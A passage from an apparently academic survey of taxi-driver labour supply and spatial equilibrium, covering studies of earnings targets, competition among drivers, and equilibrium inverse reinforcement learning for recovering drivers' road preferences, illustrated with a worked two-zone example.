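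Unexpected money is a better test of whether people have targets. Andersen, Brandon and colleagues (2014), in *Toward an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labor Supply*, gave market vendors in India surprise cash in the morning and found that it didn't affect how much they worked. As explained earlier, such a result is evidence only against a fixed daily target. The vendors may also have seen the cash as a gift, separate from the day's earnings. In Chennai, Bessone and Pugliese studied unexpected earnings from the job itself. Double pay for a short test raised the day's income by about 6 per cent, but it didn't affect later work either.

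There is also evidence that some people use targets. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson studied 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya and found that many treated the cash they needed that day as a target. They suggest that having this target helps drivers keep going in an exhausting job. Yet Bessone and Pugliese report that in a related study by Dupas, Robinson and Santiago Saavedra, random one-off payments did not reduce how much people worked. Drivers may still have a target but count only the money they earn by cycling towards it.

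The most informative experiment for New York would add money to a driver's earnings late in the shift, without warning and without moving the cab. The cancelled bookings in Singapore come closest to this so far, although they take money away. Neither longer breaks nor a drop-off in a poor area readily explains how the Singapore drivers responded.

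## What changes when drivers compete for the same passengers?

The stopping models take a driver's prospects as given. This is reasonable for one driver among thousands, but those prospects depend on what the other drivers do. If many of them stay out late, each waits longer between passengers and has less to gain by carrying on. Zhang and Ghanem (2020), in *Drivers Learn City-scale Dynamic Equilibrium*, measured this effect in New York between five and six in the evening, when cabs return from the change of shift faster than demand changes. Each extra thousand drivers lowered average takings by $2.53 an hour. The number of cabs on the road at midnight therefore reflects both how drivers feel about working at that hour and how much competition they face, and an analyst has to separate the two.

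### Two zones and a hundred cabs

Suppose 100 cabs work in two zones. Passengers spend $900 an hour on taxis in the first zone and $600 in the second, however many cabs there are, and the cabs in each zone share the fares equally. If drivers care only about money, 60 will work in the first zone and 40 in the second, and each will earn $15 an hour. If 50 worked in each zone, drivers would earn $18 an hour in the first and $12 in the second, so some would move to the first until earnings were equal.

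Now suppose every driver dislikes the second zone as much as losing $5 an hour. Drivers will work there only if it pays $5 more. With n cabs in the first zone, that means

900/n = 600/(100 − n) − 5

In the solution, about 67 cabs work in the first zone, earning $13.37 an hour each, and 33 work in the second, earning $18.37. The $5 gap in pay reveals the drivers' dislike of the second zone. The split alone would not reveal it, because most cabs would work in the first zone even if drivers had no such dislike.

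But the gap reveals a dislike only if drivers have settled into their best choices. Drivers who care only about money could produce the same 67 to 33 split, with the same pay, if some of them didn't know how well the second zone pays. If drivers learn what each zone pays, a gap due to ignorance should close, while one due to dislike should last.

Competition also changes what happens if drivers stop disliking the second zone, perhaps because the city repairs its roads. A driver who moved there expecting to earn $18.37 would soon earn $15, because others would have moved too.

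### Three kinds of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no driver can do better by changing policy while everyone else carries on as before. Write πᵢ for driver i's policy, π₋ᵢ for the policies of all the others, and Uᵢ for the utility driver i can expect. Then

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every driver i and every alternative policy πᵢ′

The 60 to 40 split passes this test. A driver who left the first zone would be the 41st driver in the second and earn $14.63 instead of $15.

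A quantal response equilibrium is the noisy version. Each driver picks better options more often, by the same exponential rule as before, and how good an option is depends on the equally noisy choices of the others:

Pᵢ(a) = exp(Uᵢ(a, P₋ᵢ)/σ) / Σ exp(Uᵢ(b, P₋ᵢ)/σ)

The sum is over all options b. Each driver's probabilities depend on the other drivers', so the analyst has to solve for all of them together. Noise makes a considerable difference in the two-zone example.

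| What drivers care about | Noise σ | Average split | Pay in the first zone | Pay in the second zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | None | 60 to 40 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Money | $5 | 57.5 to 42.5 | $15.64 | $14.13 |
| Money, with a $5 dislike of the second zone | None | 67.3 to 32.7 | $13.37 | $18.37 |
| Money, with a $5 dislike of the second zone | $5 | 63.5 to 36.5 | $14.18 | $16.42 |

Noise spreads drivers more evenly than the fares justify, so the richer zone gets too few cabs. An analyst who assumed no noise would infer from the second row that drivers like the second zone, by about $1.50 an hour. From the last row, the same analyst would estimate the dislike at $2.24 instead of $5.

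With thousands of drivers, nobody can keep track of each rival, and nobody needs to. In a mean-field equilibrium, each driver responds only to the distribution of the others, written m, and ignores the tiny effect of one cab on it:

U(π\*, m\*) ≥ U(π, m\*) for every policy π, where m\* is the distribution that arises when everyone follows π\*

The second half of the condition makes it an equilibrium, because it requires drivers to respond to the same crowding that their choices produce. The calculation with the $5 dislike used this kind of equilibrium. If we count whole cabs and include each driver's own effect on pay, 67 to 33 is not quite a Nash equilibrium, since a driver in the second zone could gain about five cents by moving. The exact equilibrium is 68 to 32, but the difference would be negligible in a fleet of 13,000.

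### When drivers start and stop

Economists have estimated equilibrium models of the whole New York taxi market, which let them recalculate what everyone would do under different rules. *Frictions in a Competitive, Regulated Market* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Salz, 2018) models when drivers work, using about four months of Monday-to-Thursday trips from 2011 and 2012 for all 13,520 medallions.

In Fréchette and his co-authors' model, a driver on a shift decides every hour whether to carry on, based on much the same factors as in the stopping model described earlier. The model also includes a penalty for keeping the cab past its usual changeover time, which they estimate at between $72 and $92 an hour. For each idle cab, a potential driver compares the value of a whole shift, less the lease fee, with the value of staying at home.

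Competition enters through the time it takes to find a passenger. If a ride lasts e minutes on average, a search lasts s minutes, and a driver with a passenger earns at the hourly rate r, then

hourly pay = r · e / (e + s)

With 12-minute rides and 8-minute searches, a driver has a passenger 60 per cent of the time. If searches lengthen to 12 minutes, that share falls to 50 per cent and pay falls by a sixth. In the records, the average search took between 5 and 16 minutes, depending on the time of day.

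How long a driver searches for a passenger depends on how many people are waiting, which the records omit. Fréchette and his co-authors therefore simulated a simplified Manhattan in which empty cabs turn at random at each junction and passengers give up after 20 minutes. If the same number of empty cabs find passengers faster in the same traffic, more people must have been waiting, so the drivers' search times could be used to estimate how many people wanted a cab in each hour and how long they waited. They found that when waits are 1 per cent longer, about 1.2 per cent fewer people look for a taxi.

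In equilibrium, hourly pay leads a certain number of drivers to work, and that number, together with the passengers it attracts, results in the same hourly pay. Drivers don't need to follow particular rivals, since they can learn all they need to know about the competition from hourly pay. In this respect, the model is close to a mean-field game.

Fréchette and colleagues then calculated what would happen if the city issued 10 per cent more medallions.

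| | Existing medallions | 10% more, same number of passengers | 10% more, passengers respond to shorter waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabs working in an average hour | 6,727 | 7,049 | 7,361 |
| Average search for a passenger | 7.60 minutes | 8.27 minutes | 7.68 minutes |
| Average wait for a cab | 2.60 minutes | 2.33 minutes | 2.43 minutes |
| Drivers' hourly takings | $40.37 | $39.01 | $40.22 |

The extra cabs would cost each driver $1.36 an hour if the number of passengers stayed the same, but only 15 cents once shorter waits attract more passengers. This effect is strongest when the streets are quiet. With the numbers of cabs and waiting passengers typical of late at night, 10 per cent more of each would produce 11 per cent more rides.

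The model reproduces the daily rise and fall in the number of working cabs well, but it is less convincing about what individual drivers want. It assumes that drivers have no earnings targets, and the estimated noise in each hourly decision is $59, although an hour's work brings in only about $39. This noise inflates the apparent value of a day off. A shift earns about $364, or $252 after the lease fee of about $112, but the estimated average value of not working is $300 or more. Fréchette and his co-authors explain that the noise makes going to work look more attractive than the money alone would, because a driver can wait for a good moment to quit. The value of staying at home then has to be higher to explain why drivers sometimes do. When the researchers let the cost of working vary more freely over the day, the noise shrank, and so did the value of a day off for drivers of fleet cabs.

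### Where drivers search

Buchholz (2021), in *Spatial Equilibrium, Search Frictions and Dynamic Efficiency in the Taxi Industry*, fixes drivers' hours and lets them choose where to look for passengers. He uses data on New York weekday trips between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. in August and September 2012. He divides the city into 39 areas and the day into five-minute periods, and assumes that 11,500 cabs are out the whole time.

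A driver who hasn't found a passenger by the end of a period can stay, move to a neighbouring area or head for an airport. The value of an area depends on the chance of finding a passenger there, the likely fare less fuel, and the prospects wherever that passenger wants to go. The chance of finding one within five minutes is

p = 1 − exp(−λ/(αv))

where λ is the number of passengers expected, v is the number of empty cabs, and α measures how hard it is for the two to find each other in that part of the city. With α = 1 and 100 of each, a driver has a 63 per cent chance. If another 100 cabs arrive, the chance falls to 39 per cent, while the number of rides rises only from 63 to 79.

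Drivers also have private reasons for preferring one area at a given moment, such as already facing that way, and these lead to the usual exponential choice rule. They know what an average day is like but not how today's demand differs from it, and each is too small to affect the others. The resulting equilibrium is close to a noisy mean-field equilibrium, and Buchholz proves that it is unique. Good areas attract cabs until longer searches for passengers cancel out the better fares, so all areas are worth almost the same to a driver. Small differences remain because moving between areas takes time and fuel.

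The taxi market can work badly even when every driver chooses sensibly. Buchholz estimates that about 5,800 cabs are empty at any moment, yet 53,000 people try and fail to find one during an average day shift. This is partly because the fare for a given distance is mostly the same wherever the trip starts, so drivers have little reason to go where cabs are scarce. Fares that varied with the pickup area could increase the share of time cabs spend with passengers by up to 9 per cent.

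This model can't be used to find out whether drivers dislike an area. The records show where cabs picked people up but not where the empty cabs were. Buchholz infers their positions by assuming that drivers are in equilibrium and care only about fares and fuel, apart from private reasons that vary at random. Suppose an analyst treated the two-zone example in the same way, ignoring noise and travel costs. From recorded fares of $900 and $600, the analyst would conclude that the cabs were split 60 to 40, even if the true split was 67 to 33. The error in the estimated positions of the empty cabs would hide the $5 dislike. The time drivers wait between trips might reveal it, but Buchholz uses those waits to estimate the amount of noise.

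### A pay rise for one driver or for all

Competition also explains why drivers as a group may barely respond to better fares even if each of them would work longer for more money. Using their model of a driver without an earnings target, Buchholz and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.83 for a single driver whose pay rises by 18 per cent. They estimate an elasticity of only 0.12 for the September 2012 fare rise, when the city raised everyone's fares by about the same percentage.

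A general fare rise means more money per trip, but it also encourages other drivers to work longer and discourages some passengers, so drivers spend longer searching for their next passenger. To include these effects, Buchholz and his co-authors used data from the two months after the fare rise to repeat their counts of what usually follows each drop-off. They simulated drivers with the same costs of working before and after the rise.

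| Shift | Elasticity if one driver's pay rises | Elasticity if all fares rise |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday, day | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Weekday, night | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Weekend, day | 0.76 | −0.28 |
| Weekend, night | 0.87 | 0.19 |

Simulated drivers on weekend day shifts worked less after the fare rise, although none of them had an earnings target. So we can infer little about what an individual driver wants from a negative response to a market-wide change. The estimates also compare summer with autumn, so if business changes with the season, some of the difference has nothing to do with fares.

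Evidence from Uber supports this. In *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (2023), Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, two of whom worked for Uber, studied fare changes in 36 American cities between June 2014 and January 2017. After a fare increase, drivers at first earned more per hour and began to work more, but within about eight weeks their hourly earnings had returned to roughly the old level. A 10 per cent increase in the basic fare reduced the share of time that drivers had a passenger by about 7 per cent and Uber's average surcharge for busy periods by about 2 per cent. Together, these reductions almost exactly offset the higher fare (1.10 × 0.93 × 0.98 ≈ 1).

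Drivers nevertheless continued to work more hours than before. Hall and colleagues suggest that hourly earnings may have risen slightly. They estimate a rise of 0.7 per cent, though the margin of error includes zero. Drivers' costs may also have fallen, because they drive about 30 per cent slower without a passenger and so cover fewer miles. Someone comparing only hours with hourly earnings might instead conclude that drivers had come to like driving more. Pay may not return to its old level as fully in New York's taxi trade, because the city limits the number of cabs, whereas Uber did not limit the number of drivers.

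### Are drivers in equilibrium at all?

Zhang and Ghanem think that New York's drivers are in equilibrium, and that newcomers learn it within about a year. In their model, each driver divides working time among the city's streets to earn as much as possible. The only Nash equilibrium is for all drivers to divide their time in the same way, with an extra hour bringing in the same amount on every street they search. The model predicts that drivers will reach this equilibrium without having to work it out, by moving towards streets that pay better or by copying each other.

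To test this, Zhang and Ghanem used 870 million trips made by about 50,000 regular drivers from 2009 to 2013. They sorted streets into ten groups with equal numbers of pickups and checked whether each driver's pickups were spread across the groups like the whole fleet's. Fewer than 4 per cent of drivers differed from the fleet by a large and statistically significant amount. New drivers differed more at first. If 100 experienced drivers were ranked by how much they differ from the fleet, the typical newcomer would move 10 to 20 places closer to the fleet's pattern in their second year. Newcomers who stayed in the job longest were also closer to the pattern than others who started at the same time.

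This is good evidence that drivers become alike, but they could do so without reaching the model's equilibrium. In the two-zone example, 100 drivers who each spent 67 per cent of their time in the first zone would pass the test perfectly, whether they disliked the second zone or had not noticed how well it paid.

The requirement that drivers earn the same for their search time on every street is harder to check, because the records don't show where drivers searched. Zhang and Ghanem assumed that each driver took the shortest route from one drop-off to the next pickup, and looked only at weekdays between six and seven in the evening, when searches are short. Most streets had similar amounts of search time for each dollar of fares, but the poorest streets seemed to have too many cabs and the richest too few. Zhang and Ghanem attribute this pattern largely to errors in the assumed routes. A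 quantal response equilibrium also predicts it, as the second row of the two-zone table shows.

In August 2013, the city allowed a new fleet of green cabs to pick up passengers in the street outside central Manhattan. The prediction, which did not depend on guessing routes, was that yellow-cab drivers would move towards the centre, where they had no new competition. In the last two months of the year, a smaller share of their pickups came from the area bordering the centre. This shows that drivers respond to competition in the expected direction, but not that they respond by the right amount.

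Xia and Chong (2021), in *No Magic for Market Entry in the Field*, had the position of 2,728 Singapore taxis every 15 seconds from April to June 2014, and knew whether each had a passenger, was free or was on a break, so they could see where empty cabs went. Most of the drivers started and finished at regular times and places, so their main decision was where to look for passengers. The paper's title refers to laboratory games in which people choose which of several markets to enter and spread across them almost exactly as theory predicts.

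Xia and Chong divided the island into 29 districts, counting the airport as one, and estimated how much an extra hour in each added to a driver's takings. The best and worst differed by about S$6 an hour. In June, an extra hour in one district was worth S$8.77, compared with at most S$6.12 in the four next to it, and driving there from any of them cost no more than S$2. The differences did not shrink over the three months. (The levels are oddly low, since drivers took in about S$26 an hour on average, so the differences between districts are more informative.)

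They then calculated the best district for a driver to search at each of 3.9 million moments when a cab was empty, allowing for where the next passenger might want to go. Drivers chose that district only 32 per cent of the time. Their choices cost them about S$46 a shift, or 17 per cent of what they could have earned.

The S$46 figure needs careful interpretation. About half of the decisions cost the driver less than S$1, and a driver in a noisy equilibrium would make many small errors of this kind. The calculation also assumes that each driver knew the averages for the whole three months, including weeks that hadn't happened yet, and that the other drivers wouldn't change their behaviour. One driver could have earned the extra S$46, but if all of them had gone to the same districts, competition would have eliminated the gain.

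Xia and Chong conclude that drivers lacked knowledge of the market. Drivers who had spent more of April in the district that was best at a given moment made smaller losses in May and June. An extra 10 percentage points of April working time there was associated with a loss about S$0.41 smaller per decision, compared with an average loss of S$1.69. But drivers' preferences could also explain this pattern. A driver who enjoys working in a well-paid district will go there in April and again in May, and will seem to make better decisions without knowing more than other drivers.

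Xia and Chong assume that drivers care only about money, or at least that their tastes for districts differ at random and so cancel out. If most drivers disliked the same district, its higher pay would compensate them for working there but would look like a missed opportunity. The Singapore results are therefore strong evidence against an exact equilibrium among drivers who want only money, but they do not rule out an equilibrium with noise or shared dislikes.

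The New York and Singapore findings are also compatible, because Zhang and Ghanem mainly measured whether drivers found passengers in the same places as other drivers, while Xia and Chong measured whether they searched in the places that paid best. Inexperience alone is unlikely to explain the gaps in Singapore, because the drivers there had been with their company for an average of 2.4 years, well over the year that newcomers in New York needed to match the other drivers.

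## How is an unknown reward recovered from drivers in equilibrium?

The equilibrium models in the last section begin with a short list of things that drivers might care about, such as fares, fuel and hours. GPS records of empty cabs could reveal much more, because a driver looking for passengers chooses a new road at every junction. To use such records, an analyst has to find a reward under which the recorded traffic is an equilibrium. Write r for the reward, π for the policy that the drivers share and m for the traffic of empty cabs. An acceptable reward has to meet three conditions:

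1. π is a best response, or a noisily best one, to the traffic m when the reward is r.
2. m is the traffic that results when every driver follows π.
3. m matches the recorded traffic.

The single-driver methods described earlier leave out the second condition. They treat the chance of finding a passenger as a fixed property of each road, although it depends on how many other cabs are searching there. When the analyst tries a different reward, all the simulated drivers change their routes, so their chances of finding a passenger should change too.

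In the two-zone example with a $5 dislike of the second zone, about 67 of the 100 drivers work in the first zone for $13.37 an hour and 33 in the second for $18.37. Suppose an analyst observes all of this except the dislike and tries three values for it, ignoring noise.

| Dislike of the second zone | Predicted split if pay stays fixed | Predicted split in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 0 to 100 | 66 to 34 |
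| $5 | Any split | 67 to 33 |
| $6 | 100 to 0 | 69 to 31 |

If pay stays fixed, a dislike of $4 makes the second zone $1 better for every driver, so the whole fleet moves there. In equilibrium, pay in the second zone falls as drivers arrive, and only about one driver moves. Noise would make the predicted moves less abrupt but would not remove the error. The fixed-pay calculation is correct only at the true value, where drivers are indifferent between the zones. An analyst can therefore use it to check whether a reward is consistent with the recorded traffic, but not to predict where drivers would go if something changed.

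### The chance of a passenger on each road

*Equilibrium Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Ride-hailing Vehicle Network* (Oda, 2021) presents a method that includes all three conditions and works on individual roads. It covers drivers who look for passengers in the street rather than through an app. Drivers choose each road by the usual exponential rule, so the equilibrium is noisy. As in Buchholz's model, they know what demand is normal for the time of day but not how today's demand differs from it.

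The method needs a formula for how a driver's chances depend on the number of other cabs. For a given road and half-hour, let λ be the rate at which people start looking for a taxi, μ the rate at which empty cabs pass, and σ the rate at which a waiting person gives up. Oda assumes that the number of people waiting follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λ/(μ + σ). A passing cab then finds at least one of them with probability

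ρ = 1 − exp(−λ/(μ + σ))

(The printed version of this formula lacks the minus sign in the exponent, which would make the probability negative. Oda's later approximation, ρ ≈ λ/(μ + σ), is correct only with the sign. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing*, use a similar formula that includes it.)

Suppose ten people an hour start looking for a taxi on a road, and each gives up after three minutes on average, so σ is 20 an hour. If 30 empty cabs pass every hour, each has an 18 per cent chance of finding a passenger, and there are 5.4 rides an hour. If 60 pass, the chance falls to 12 per cent and rides rise to 7.1 an hour. The extra cabs pick up some people who would have given up, but mostly they take passengers from other cabs.

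GPS records show the rides but not the people who gave up waiting, so Oda has to estimate λ and σ. One level of traffic isn't enough for this. With 30 cabs an hour, six people an hour who never give up would also produce an 18 per cent chance. With 60 cabs, those six people would produce a 10 per cent chance instead of 12. Oda therefore compares days on which different numbers of cabs passed along the same road. The comparison is valid only if the extra cabs weren't a response to more people wanting a taxi that day.

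### From road costs to traffic and back

The method has an inner loop, which calculates the traffic that a given reward would produce, and an outer loop, which adjusts the reward. The inner loop has six steps:

1. Guess how many empty cabs pass along each road.
2. Use the formula to calculate the chance of a passenger on each road.
3. Calculate how many cabs become empty on each road, from the number of occupied cabs, the average length of a ride and passengers' usual destinations.
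4. Find the best noisy policy for one driver who faces these chances.
5. Send the whole fleet through the network with that policy, and count the empty cabs on each road.
6. Move the guess part of the way towards the new count, and go back to step 2 until the two nearly agree.

In step 4, the value of taking a particular road is

Q = r + ρ · E[γʰ V(drop-off)] + (1 − ρ) · γ^τ V(next road)

where r is the reward for driving along it, h is the length of the ride if the driver finds a passenger, and τ is the time it takes to reach the next road without one. V is the value of being at a place with an empty cab, and γ is the discount factor. This is the kind of calculation that Rust's bus manager made, except that ρ depends on what the other drivers do.

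Moving only part of the way in step 6 prevents the calculation from swinging back and forth. In the example of two-zone drivers who care only about money, with a noise scale of $5, suppose the calculation starts with 50 cabs in each zone. Pay is $18 in the first zone and $12 in the second, and the noisy best response puts 77 cabs in the first. If the guess moved all the way to that response, pay in the first zone would drop below $12, and the next response would leave only about six cabs there. If the guess moves a fifth of the way each time, the number of cabs in the first zone goes from 50 to 55.4, 57.0 and 57.4, and settles at about 57.5.

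Because all drivers share a policy, the calculation takes no longer for thousands of cabs than for a hundred. For a city the size of Yokohama, it takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor.

The outer loop then compares the simulated traffic with the recorded traffic. If real cabs use a road more than the simulated ones do, the method lowers the cost of that road, and if they use it less, the method raises the cost. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same rule. The method then runs the inner loop again with the new costs, for 100 rounds in all.

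In equilibrium, the rule is only approximate. Changing the cost of one road also changes the traffic, and with it the chance of finding a passenger, which adds a second term to the gradient. Oda omits this term, arguing that the chance of finding a passenger on any one road is usually small. The approximation should therefore be more accurate on quiet streets than outside a busy station.

### The test in Yokohama

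Oda had the positions of empty taxis in Yokohama, recorded every three to ten seconds. Unlike the New York records, these show where drivers searched. The road network had 10,765 segments and 18,649 possible moves from one segment to the next. Oda fitted the costs to twelve weeks of data starting in July 2019, using Mondays to Thursdays from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. The first test period was eight weeks from mid-December 2019, and the second four weeks from April 2020, when the pandemic had sharply reduced demand.

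The score is the difference between simulated and recorded traffic on each road, weighted by the road's length and divided by the total recorded traffic. A perfect simulation scores 0, and one that covers the right total distance but entirely on the wrong roads scores 2. In a further test, Oda removed all demand in one district, Nishi-ku.

| How the simulated drivers behave | Winter | April 2020 | Winter, without Nishi-ku | April 2020, without Nishi-ku |
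|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise travel time, given last summer's traffic | 2.867 | 2.381 | 2.780 | 2.321 |
| Minimise travel time, in equilibrium | 0.943 | 1.076 | 0.923 | 1.078 |
| Copy the turns that drivers made last summer | 0.230 | 0.349 | 0.726 | 0.813 |
| Follow the learned costs, in equilibrium | 0.223 | 0.328 | 0.291 | 0.391 |

The drivers have the same aim in the first two rows, but the mismatch falls by more than half when they respond to competition from each other. Scores above 2 mean the simulated cabs also drove much further without passengers than the real ones, presumably because they crowded onto the same roads.

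The learned costs do far better than travel time alone, which Oda takes as a sign that drivers care about more than reaching likely passengers quickly. But they do only slightly better than copying, which uses no theory of what drivers want. In April 2020, when demand collapsed, the two methods scored 0.328 and 0.349. Another row in Oda's results, apparently based on the turns that drivers made in the test period itself, gives scores of 0.099 in winter and 0.123 in April, so both methods left considerable room for improvement.

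The learned costs have a clear advantage only in the last two columns. A copied policy keeps sending cabs into Nishi-ku after the passengers have gone, while drivers in the equilibrium model turn away. However, Oda created the traffic for this comparison by deleting the trips in Nishi-ku from the records. The remaining trips came from drivers who had chosen their routes while Nishi-ku was as busy as usual. If its passengers had really disappeared, the cabs that normally search there would have gone elsewhere and competed with the rest. So the test shows that a copied policy fails when demand moves, but not that the learned costs predict how drivers would respond.

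Oda also deleted the training data for a random 10 per cent of road segments. The learned costs then scored 0.411 in winter and 0.543 in April, while copying scored 0.542 and 0.642. An equilibrium model can partly fill in the missing data because the traffic on a road has to come from the roads leading to it.

### What the road costs mean

The learned costs don't reliably show which roads drivers like and dislike, because of several features of the method.

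First, the costs were learned without fares. Oda's full reward for taking a road is the expected fare minus the cost of driving there. The expected fare depends on the traffic, which made the gradient too hard to calculate, so Oda dropped the fare and found that learning became more stable. Passengers can still be worth finding in the trained model, because a driver incurs no road costs during a ride and the next search is delayed. But the costs can't be converted into money, so they can't show how much income a driver would give up to avoid a road.

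When the model leaves out fares, the recovered costs also include some of the effects of money. In the two-zone example, drivers who care only about pay, with a noise scale of $5, split 57.5 to 42.5. An analyst who left out pay would have to attribute this split to a dislike of the second zone worth about $1.50 an hour, which the drivers don't have. Similarly, if real cabs often use a road because it leads to good fares, Oda's method can explain this by giving the road a low cost.

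The method also has a lot of freedom to fit the data. The reward includes features that anyone could interpret, such as travel time, class of road and type of turn. But each of the 18,649 moves also has its own free parameter, which Oda estimates separately for five periods of the day, giving more than 93,000 in all, though a penalty discourages extreme values. The reward also includes how often drivers had used the road in an earlier batch of data. The method can therefore reproduce a habit, a shared mistake or the effect of a taxi rank as easily as a preference. Oda reports no version with only the interpretable features, so it's unclear how much of the improvement over travel time comes from drivers' aims and how much from the extra freedom.

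All drivers also share one reward. Oda acknowledges that real drivers differ, for instance because they work from different garages. If drivers tend to search near their own garage, the shared reward will make the whole fleet appear to like the streets around every garage.

Finally, the method relies on the inner loop finding the same equilibrium as the real drivers. Gao and colleagues study a richer model, in which taxis slow each other down and drivers can refuse a passenger. They prove that an equilibrium exists but note that a general road network may have several. If the inner loop found a different one, the outer loop would change the road costs to compensate. Gao and colleagues calculate equilibria from known rewards rather than estimating rewards from data, but they show that leaving out congestion, as Oda's model does by keeping travel times fixed, can affect predictions. In one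 simulated network, drivers who took congestion into account paid $50,500 in tolls to enter a central area, compared with $47,600 for drivers who ignored it.

The costs can still be useful for planning. Oda used them to simulate different numbers of cabs, from half the current number to one and a half times as many, and looked for the number that brought in the most revenue after costs. The result was fewer cabs between the end of the morning rush and about four in the afternoon, and more in the late afternoon. This assumes that the road costs would stay the same with a different number of cabs, which is doubtful if some roads have low costs because they lead to good fares. More competition would make those roads less attractive.

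### Treating the other drivers as a crowd

Other researchers have studied how to infer rewards in mean-field games in general, where each agent responds only to the distribution of the others. The first method, by Yang, Ye and colleagues in 2018, treated the whole population as a single decision-maker that maximises its average reward, so an analyst could apply ordinary IRL to the population.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, showed that this gives biased answers unless the agents really are cooperating. (This is Yang Chen of the University of Auckland, not the Chen of the Uber experiment.) In the two-zone example, the fleet earns $1,500 an hour however the cabs are divided, provided each zone has at least one. If drivers dislike the second zone, a manager who wants to maximise their average reward should send just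 one cab there. An analyst who sees 33 cabs there and assumes that the fleet acts like this manager has to conclude that drivers don't dislike the second zone at all, when in fact their dislike is equivalent to $5 an hour. Chen and colleagues remark that an equilibrium is also best for the group if it is the only one, but this example is an exception, because its only equilibrium is not best for the group.

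Their own method looks at individuals. It takes the recorded crowd as given and searches for a reward that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

reward the agents actually earned − reward of the best policy against the same crowd

This can't be positive, and it is zero when nobody could have done better. Under the true reward, the agents' behaviour must be a best response to the actual crowd, so the method doesn't have to solve for a new equilibrium for each reward it tries. This is the same check as the one with fixed pay at the start of this section. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the true reward is among the solutions, but so is a reward of zero everywhere.

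They tested the method on five small simulated models, each with 100 agents, and on a simulated battle between two groups of 64. In the three small models where agents competed, the rewards from the individual method nearly reproduced the original behaviour, while those from the population method led to larger errors. In the two cooperative models, both methods did well, but the individual method needed fewer runs because each run gives it 100 separate records to learn from, while the population method gets a single record of the crowd.

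This method assumes that agents never choose a worse option. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the exact equilibrium with a noisy one, in which agents maximise their reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus leads to the familiar exponential rule and ensures exactly one best policy against any given crowd, but it guarantees a single equilibrium only when the noise is large enough compared with the rewards.

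Noise lets the analyst calculate how likely each recorded path is under a candidate reward. But that probability also depends on the crowd the reward would produce, which has no formula. Chen and colleagues again substitute the recorded crowd, and prove that the estimated reward approaches the best-fitting one as the number of records grows. To avoid adding up all possible paths, they train two neural networks against each other. One generates paths, and the other is trained to distinguish them from recorded ones, using a score that serves as the estimated reward. This method can handle much larger problems than Oda's step-by-step calculation, but the experiments are again simulations.

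More recent papers focus on stronger guarantees and more flexible rewards. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, study crowds whose distribution stays the same over time. For taxis, this assumption would suit one half-hour of the day better than a whole shift. They replace the weighted sum of chosen features with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are. The reward for a situation then depends on how closely it resembles a set of reference situations, so the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance how the features combine.

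Anahtarci and colleagues prove that the likelihood changes smoothly with the reward, so they can fit the reward by gradient ascent. They test their kernel method on a simulated traffic game in which drivers' preferences reverse depending on the situation. It recovered the drivers' policy with less than a tenth of the error of a weighted sum with a similar number of parameters. Such flexibility might matter for real drivers like the one in Shenzhen, whose estimated tastes reversed between the east and west of the city. Anahtarci and colleagues are motivated mainly by route choice and note that drivers differ in how they weigh time, fuel, tolls, familiarity and risk, but their model gives every driver the same reward.

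Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, extend this work to agents who care about their long-run average reward and don't discount the future, such as a driver who judges the job by typical hourly earnings. The mathematics is harder without discounting, which normally ensures that repeated value calculations converge. Alkır and colleagues instead assume that, whatever policy an agent follows, the places it visits in the long run don't depend on where it started. They prove that their algorithms converge, both for weighted sums and for kernels, and test them on simulated examples of malware spreading and consumer choice.

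Both teams assume that the analyst knows the crowd's distribution and the long-run feature averages exactly, though in practice the analyst would have to estimate them from limited records. Both also measure success by how closely the recovered policy matches the original. As in Yokohama, a good score shows only that the method can reproduce behaviour, which different rewards may do equally well. Alkır and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their aim as recovering a policy that explains what the agents did.

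### Drivers who want different things

A reward that is assumed to be the same for every driver can fit the market perfectly and still be badly wrong. Suppose that 50 of the 100 drivers in the two-zone example dislike the second zone by $5 an hour and the other 50 don't mind it. In equilibrium, 40 of the drivers who don't mind work in the second zone, everyone else works in the first, and all of them earn $15. An analyst who assumed a shared reward would see equal pay in the two zones and conclude that nobody dislikes the second one. Records of where each driver works would show that half of them never go there, but not how strongly they dislike it.

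It is possible to give each person a separate reward in small groups. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) did this for bus and subway passengers in Shenzhen in *Inferring Passengers' Interactive Choices on Public Transits via MA-AL*, using smart-card records from the second half of 2016. They treated people who made the same journey at the same time as players of a game, because each adds to the crowding the others experience. Each passenger had separate weights on cost, remaining travel time, number of transfers, number of available routes and crowding.

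The algorithm takes the passengers in turn. It holds its current estimate of the other passengers' behaviour fixed and looks for weights under which the passenger's recorded choice beats the alternatives by the largest margin. It then calculates the best policy for those weights and moves on to the next passenger, repeating this until the estimates stop changing. It maximises the margin because a reward of zero would otherwise fit any behaviour.

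They assume that each passenger follows a fixed policy, always making the same choice in the same situation, because fewer than 1 per cent of passengers in a two-week sample ever changed their route for a repeated journey. But this finding also raises a doubt about the game. Crowding presumably varies from day to day, so people who never switch may be following a habit and paying little attention to the other passengers.

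In one of the two case studies, five people travelled from Cuizhu to Grand Theatre. One took the subway, two took a cheap, slow bus and two took a faster, more expensive one. The subway passenger's weight on crowding was −0.98, while both passengers on the faster bus had positive weights, which would mean they liked crowding. Although those two made the same choice, their weights on cost were +0.25 and −0.06. With three options, a passenger's choice provides only two comparisons, too few to determine five weights. The other case study, of six passengers, has the same problem. Three people who took the same direct subway line all seemed to like crowding, but they may simply have wanted the direct line.

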